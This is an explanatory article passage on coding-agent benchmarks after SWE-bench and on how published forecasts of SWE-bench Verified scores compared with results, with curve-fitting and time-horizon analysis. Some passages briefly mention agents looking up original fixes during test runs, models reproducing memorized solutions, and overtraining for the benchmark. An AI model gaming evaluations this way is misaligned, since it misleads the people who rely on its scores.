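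A full audit trail is harder to publish for a private test, because revealing the hidden requirements would give away part of the answers. A developer could still publish the share of tasks that failed review and show the rest of the audit trail to an outside auditor. Public benchmarks like Pro mostly avoid this problem because their tasks and tests are already online.

### What launches report instead

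By late 2026 many announcements of coding models no longer featured SWE-bench. For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the coding tests listed in Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, are Terminal-Bench, FrontierCode and CursorBench. Cognition, whose Devin agent had made its name with a SWE-bench score in 2024, left the benchmark out of its main comparison table when it released its own model, SWE-2.1, on 24 November. These are some of the results from Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026):

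| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Sol | Gemini 4 Neon | Kimi K3.1 | SWE-2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 65.8 | 61.5 | 65.2 | 59.7 | 50.0 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 47.3 | 43.8 | 46.2 | 19.9 | 41.3 |
| ProgramBench | 65.0 | 66.0 | 45.0 | 31.5 | 44.0 |
| SWE-Atlas QA | 77.4 | 61.3 | 71.8 | 70.2 | 71.0 |
| SWE-Marathon 1.2 | 73.1 | 68.8 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 54.9 |

FrontierCode is the closest to SWE-bench. Its 132 tasks require changes to real open-source projects, but the tasks are not public. The grading is meant to show whether a maintainer would merge the result. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, a patch scores zero if it fails any essential check and between 70% and 100% otherwise, depending on how many lesser checks it passes. A program also searches the record of each run for signs that the agent looked up the original fix, and the patch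 scores zero if it finds any.

The other tests cover work that SWE-bench leaves out. Terminal-Bench has 66 command-line tasks in fields such as security and scientific computing. SWE-Atlas has 124 questions about how existing code behaves. In ProgramBench, the model writes a new program from a description, and SWE-Marathon consists of 20 very long projects.

These tests separate models better than Verified did by then. Kimi K3.1 is six points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench but 27 points behind on FrontierCode. In Cognition's table, GPT-6.2 Sol has the best score on ProgramBench and the worst on SWE-Atlas. FrontierCode is Cognition's own benchmark, which is a reason for caution about SWE-2.1's good result on it, though three competitors score higher in the table.

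The new tests change too often to provide a long record like Verified's. Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in June, DeepSWE with FrontierCode 1.1 in October, and FrontierCode 1.1 with its own version of FrontierCode 2.0 in November.

They may not stay difficult for long either. When *SWE-Marathon* (2026) appeared in June, the best agents solved fewer than 30% of its tasks, and the average attempt used 27 million tokens. Five months later, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.1% in Cognition's table. Cognition used a later version of the test, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the revision alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points.

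## Forecasts compared with what happened

Most published forecasts of SWE-bench Verified scores for the end of 2025 were too high, typically by six to nine points. The record score then rose so quickly in the spring of 2026 that several forecasts for that year were too low.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made one of the earliest forecasts in late 2024, soon after the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49%. He said that the best score had risen from 3% to 50% in ten months and added, "I think in another year we'll probably be at 90%" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He then said that he didn't know and that it "might even be less than that", which could mean less time or a lower score.

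At about the same time, the website AI Digest ran a survey, *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), that asked people to predict the best score on Verified by 31 December 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the survey had 421 forecasters and the median prediction was 88%.

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used a statistical model to make two forecasts for January 2026. They expected 87% from the best agents and 54% from agents with a simple, general-purpose scaffold. (Another passage of the paper has 85% and 55%.)

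The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027* that April, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research by 2027. In a footnote, the group predicted that "mid-2025 agents" would score 85% on Verified. Eli Lifland, a co-author, later explained in a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (wingspan, 2025) that "mid-2025" meant the end of August. Another commenter, Aaron Staley, extended a straight line through Anthropic's scores and got 83% for the same date.

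| Forecast | Made | Target date | Predicted | Actual | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Late 2024 | Late 2025 | 90% | 80.9% | +9.1 |
| AI Digest survey, median | Around December 2024 | End of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 |
| Pimpale and colleagues, best agents | February 2025 | January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% | +6.1 |
| Pimpale and colleagues, simple scaffold | February 2025 | January 2026 | 54% | 76.4% | −22.4 |
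| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | End of August 2025 | 85% | 74.9% | +10.1 |
| Staley's straight line | July 2025 | End of August 2025 | 83% | 74.9% | +8.1 |

The actual scores are the single-attempt records that developers had reported by the target date, except the 76.4% for a simple scaffold, which is Claude Opus 4.5's score in Vals AI's shell-only test. The error in Amodei's forecast would be larger if the year it covered ended before 24 November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 set the record of 80.9%.

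### Straight lines

The simplest method is to extend a line through past scores. Staley used four of Anthropic's scores, from 33.4% in June 2024 to 72.7% in May 2025. They rise by about 3.5 points a month and lie close to a straight line, so extending it by three months gave a forecast of 83%.

A good fit to past scores did little to make a forecast accurate, because a percentage cannot keep rising at a constant rate. Staley's line would have passed 100% in January 2026. Amodei spoke of extrapolating "the straight curve", but his forecast allowed for a slowdown, since the pace he described, 47 points in ten months, would have brought the score to 100% in less than a year.

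Staley also distrusted the extrapolation, and his judgement turned out to be more accurate. He doubted that any model would reach 85% by the end of August, because Claude Opus 4 had not beaten the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's newest coding model had barely beaten o3. He took this as a sign that the remaining tasks were quite difficult.

### S-curves and log-odds

An S-curve avoids impossible scores. It rises slowly near 0%, fastest around 50%, and slowly again near 100%. The usual choice is the logistic function:

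$$y=\sigma(ax+b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(ax+b)}}$$

Here $y$ is the score, $x$ is the date, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that the forecaster fits to past results. Rearranging gives

$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y}=ax+b$$

The left side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of solved tasks to failed ones. An S-curve in the score becomes a straight line in log-odds, which is easy to extend by hand.

Take GPT-4o's 33.2% in August 2024 and GPT-5's 74.9% in August 2025. Their log-odds are

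$$\ln\frac{0.332}{0.668}\approx-0.70\qquad\text{and}\qquad\ln\frac{0.749}{0.251}\approx1.09$$

The slope is 1.79 a year. Since $e^{1.79}\approx6$, the odds grew sixfold, from about one solved task for every two failures to about three for every one. Half a year later, in February 2026, the log-odds should be $1.09+0.90=1.99$, which converts back to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.99}}\approx 88\%$$

Extending the same slope from August 2025 gives 93% for June 2026. The actual record was 80.9% in February, seven points below the forecast for that month, and 95.5% in June, 2.5 points above the forecast.

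Other curves through the same two scores give very different answers:

| Method | February 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 96% | 110% |
| S-curve that levels off at 100% | 88% | 93% |
| Failure rate that halves at a steady pace | 85% | 89% |
| S-curve that levels off at 83.6% | 81% | 82% |
| Actual record | 80.9% | 95.5% |

The last curve uses the ceiling implied by OpenAI's audit of faulty tasks. To include a ceiling $L$, a forecaster replaces $1-y$ with $L-y$ in the log-odds and multiplies the logistic function by $L$. The resulting forecast matches the February record almost exactly but misses the June record by 13 points. A forecaster who checked it in February would have had good reason to think the benchmark had reached its limit.

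Two scores are not enough to determine a curve, and the predictions depend on which score it starts from. Amazon Q Developer scored 38.8% in July 2024, higher than GPT-4o's 33.2% that summer. Starting the S-curve from Amazon Q Developer's score instead lowers its predictions to about 86% for February and 91% for June.

The record also moves in steps, because it changes only when a developer publishes a better score. The S-curve through GPT-4o and GPT-5 reaches 90% in March 2026, and the actual record passed 90% in April. A forecast can therefore predict the date of a milestone almost correctly and still be many points off shortly before it. Claude Mythos Preview raised the record by 13 points in one step, so a forecast's error would be quite different in the weeks before and after its announcement.

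### Forecasting through a general ability score

Pimpale and colleagues made the forecast in two steps. They first predicted models' general ability at a given date, then how well a model of that ability would do on Verified. This let them use data from many models that had never been tested on the benchmark.

Their measure of general ability was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two models and choose the one they prefer. A model's rating rises when people prefer its answers, and by more when the opponent is strong. If $x$ is the release date, $z$ the Elo rating and $y$ the score on the benchmark, the steps are

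$$z=cx+d$$

$$y=\sigma(ez+f)$$

where $e$ is a fitted constant, like $c$, $d$ and $f$. They fitted the line only to models that had the highest rating when they came out, since the aim was to predict the record. They fitted the S-curve to all the models they had tested, on the assumption that the best models follow the same relation between rating and score as the others.

Substituting one equation into the other gives $y=\sigma(ecx+ed+f)$, so the forecast is still an S-curve in the release date and a straight line in log-odds. The extra step changes which data determine the slope.

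To choose a method, Pimpale and colleagues ran a backtest, which means forecasting results that are already known. They took 38 models with scores on six older benchmarks and divided them into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the earliest group and predicted the next, then fitted it to the first two groups and predicted the third, and so on. The errors below are root mean square errors for the best models at each date, in percentage points:

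| Intermediate measure | Starting from computing power used in training | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The combined benchmark score is the first principal component, the weighted sum of a model's results that captures the most variation between models. Among forecasts that started from the release date, those using this score had the smallest error. The researchers still used Elo ratings for the real forecast because nearly all leading models had an Elo rating, while many lacked some of the benchmark results.

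The 87% forecast missed by 6.1 points, a smaller error than the backtest would suggest, even though the backtest was easier in two ways. Some of its windows covered only two months, while this forecast looked 11 months ahead, and the backtest's benchmarks mostly tested question answering, not repairing code repositories.

The same model predicted that the top score would reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The record passed 90% in April 2026, making this the most accurate published forecast of a milestone. But the interval was nearly two years wide, so a much later date would also have fit the forecast.

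The forecast for simple scaffolds was far less accurate. Pimpale and colleagues tested 17 models with a shell, a Python tool and a file editor, limited to 50 messages per task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in this setup and 62.2% in the best public scaffold that used it. From these results, they predicted that agents with simple scaffolds would reach 54% in January 2026 and 90% in January 2028. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.4% in an even simpler scaffold, though it may have been allowed more steps. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 95.0% in the same test, passing 90% about a year and a half earlier than predicted.

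The relation between Elo and score shifted, probably because developers trained their models to work as agents. Such training can make a model much better at repairing code repositories without making people much happier with its chat answers. The researchers had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious because most of their data came from before reasoning models. Their forecast was too low for simple scaffolds but too high for the best agents.

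### Expert judgement and prediction markets

AI Digest's survey relied on the judgement of people it had recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, so the participants were hardly neutral. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Most of those with experience in AI had five years or less.

Forecasters told Epoch AI that they expected a high score mainly because coding tasks suited reasoning models, laboratories were trying hard to improve on this benchmark in particular, and scores tend to rise quickly in the middle of an S-curve. All three reasons were sensible, and Epoch AI found it slightly puzzling that the score had not come closer to 90%.

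The participants also had different information, because OpenAI announced o3's score of 71.7% partway through the survey. Until then, the form listed 55.0% as the record. The median forecast was 16.3 points above o3's score, and the actual result was 9.2 points above it. Forecasters who started from 55.0% would have expected a gain of 33 points if they gave the median answer, although some of them probably gave lower ones.

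Excessive optimism about AI in general does not explain the miss. The survey covered five benchmarks, and Verified was the only one on which the median was too high:

| Benchmark | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |

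At least one skilled forecaster also expected faster progress than occurred. Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project came tenth out of 413 in the survey, but Verified was his worst question relative to the other participants, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

The group's own scenario, AI 2027, had missed by more. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's forecast of 85% with Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5% and calls progress on the benchmark "surprisingly slow". The score had risen 2.5 points from the starting 72%, about a fifth of the 13 points forecast. The record did not pass 85% until April 2026, more than seven months late. Across all the quantities it graded, the paper estimates that progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

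Early forecasts on prediction websites were also optimistic. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* gives a score of 89.3% for the end of 2025, from only 12 forecasters. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* gives 81.8%, within a point of the result. This second forecast appears to have been made later, and late forecasts are much easier because most of the year's models are already out.

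Bettors on Manifold, which uses play money, were more cautious in one undated snapshot. In *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*, they gave a 59% chance to a score from 75% to 85%, where the result fell, and 36% to anything higher.

In an early snapshot of another small market, Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher*, bettors gave 2026 a 41% chance and later years about 55%. In a later snapshot, they gave 2026 an 82% chance. Claude Fable 5 reached 95.0% in June 2026, so the early bettors had leaned towards too late a date. At least some forecasters therefore underestimated progress in 2026, although many had expected too much of 2025.

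### Time horizons on Verified tasks

METR, the nonprofit that later asked maintainers to judge AI patches, uses a different scale. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, calculated it mainly on METR's own tasks but also on Verified. They fit the formula

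$$p=\sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)\big)$$

where $p$ is the chance that the model completes a task, $t$ is the time a person needs and $h$ is the time horizon. If $t=h$, the chance is 50%. The constant $\beta$ measures how much harder longer tasks are for the model. A typical value on METR's tasks is 0.6, which means that doubling the length of a task divides the odds of success by $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8.

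For Verified, Kwa and colleagues used the time estimates by OpenAI's reviewers. They represented each band by a single length, from 3.9 minutes for tasks under 15 minutes to eight hours for those over four hours. With results from the public leaderboard, they got these horizons:

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks (minutes) | Horizon on Verified (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8.6 | 1.2 |
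| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.2 | 5.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 29.0 | 16.9 |
| o1 | 39.2 | 51.2 |

The time horizon doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. On METR's own tasks, it doubled every 143 days for models from 2024 and every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025.

The 70-day doubling time is probably too short. Kwa and colleagues timed engineers on four tasks from the shortest band, which took 33 minutes on average, not the 3.9 minutes assumed. Most of the tasks that weak models solve are in this band, so underestimating how long they take makes those models' horizons too short and later growth look steeper.

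The result for o1 may also be too high. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates a horizon from an overall score by setting $\beta$ to 0.6 and finding the $h$ at which the predicted average over all tasks equals that score. With the four time bands, this method gives 15 minutes for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 49.0%, close to the 16.9 minutes in the table. But o1's official score of 48.9% also gives about 15 minutes, while a horizon of 51 minutes corresponds to a score of about 70%. The leaderboard entry for o1 therefore probably used a stronger scaffold or several attempts per task.

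The same calculation can turn a doubling time into a forecast. Starting from 15 minutes in October 2024, a 70-day doubling time predicts a score of about 95% in late November 2025, and a 143-day doubling time predicts about 79%. The record was 80.9%. The slower trend, which Kwa and colleagues published in March 2025, would have forecast that year better than the survey or the scenario did. It would have been less accurate for June 2026, predicting about 89% when the record was 95.5%.

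Horizons lose their meaning as scores approach 100%. With $\beta$ at 0.6, a score of 95.5% corresponds to a horizon of about 15 hours, 96.0% to 17 hours and 97.0% to 24 hours. The last two scores differ by only five tasks, and nearly all the tasks are much shorter than any of these horizons.

The link between task length and difficulty also weakens. METR considers the link too weak to give a useful horizon when $\beta$, which measures it, is below 0.25 for most models. Comparing success on the shortest tasks in Vals AI's results with success on tasks that take one to four hours gives a $\beta$ of about 0.55 for GPT-5, but only 0.12 for Claude Fable 5 and 0.34 for Claude Opus 5. Fable 5 failed three of the 42 longer tasks and Opus 5 failed four, so one or two tasks can determine whether a model has a measurable horizon. METR saw the same weakening on a set of science questions as models approached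 the top score.

### Which result counts

The size of a forecast's error depends on which scores count. *Checking in on AI-2027* judges the scenario's 85% forecast much more favorably than the scenario's own authors do. It counts Claude Sonnet 4.5's 82% from late September 2025 and concludes that the forecast was three points too high and a month early. That score used parallel attempts, and the same model scored 77.2% with a single attempt.

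The footnote in *AI 2027* did not specify the number of attempts, so the forecast can reasonably be compared with either single-attempt or parallel-attempt scores. However, *AI 2027* used a starting point of 72%, which is about what o3 scored when OpenAI announced it. Comparing the forecast with a parallel-attempt score would require a starting point measured the same way.

The forecasts for the end of 2025 were too high by 30 to 46 tasks, fewer than the 82 that OpenAI later judged faulty. Unfair tests could therefore account for the whole shortfall, in which case the forecasters misjudged the benchmark rather than the models. Epoch AI doubted this because it estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty, and because the many models it had tested had together solved 87% of all the tasks.

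Newer models passed most of the 82 tasks in 2026, which supports that doubt unless they reproduced the original fixes from their training data. In that case, the forecasts for 2025 could have been right about how many issues models would be able to fix, and the later record could overstate that number.

The S-curve's forecast of 93% for June 2026 was 2.5 points, or about 12 tasks, below Claude Mythos 5's published score. Memorized solutions and weak tests could each have added that many passes, so the forecast may have been too high for the share of issues the model really fixed.

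In the same interview, Amodei also said that a score of 90% to 95% would probably represent an ability to do "a significant fraction of software engineering tasks" autonomously, provided that nobody had overtrained a model for the benchmark. The score came about five months later than he expected, and outsiders still can't check whether overtraining contributed to it. METR found that maintainers would not merge about half of the passing patches it studied, but those patches came from models that scored below 80%.
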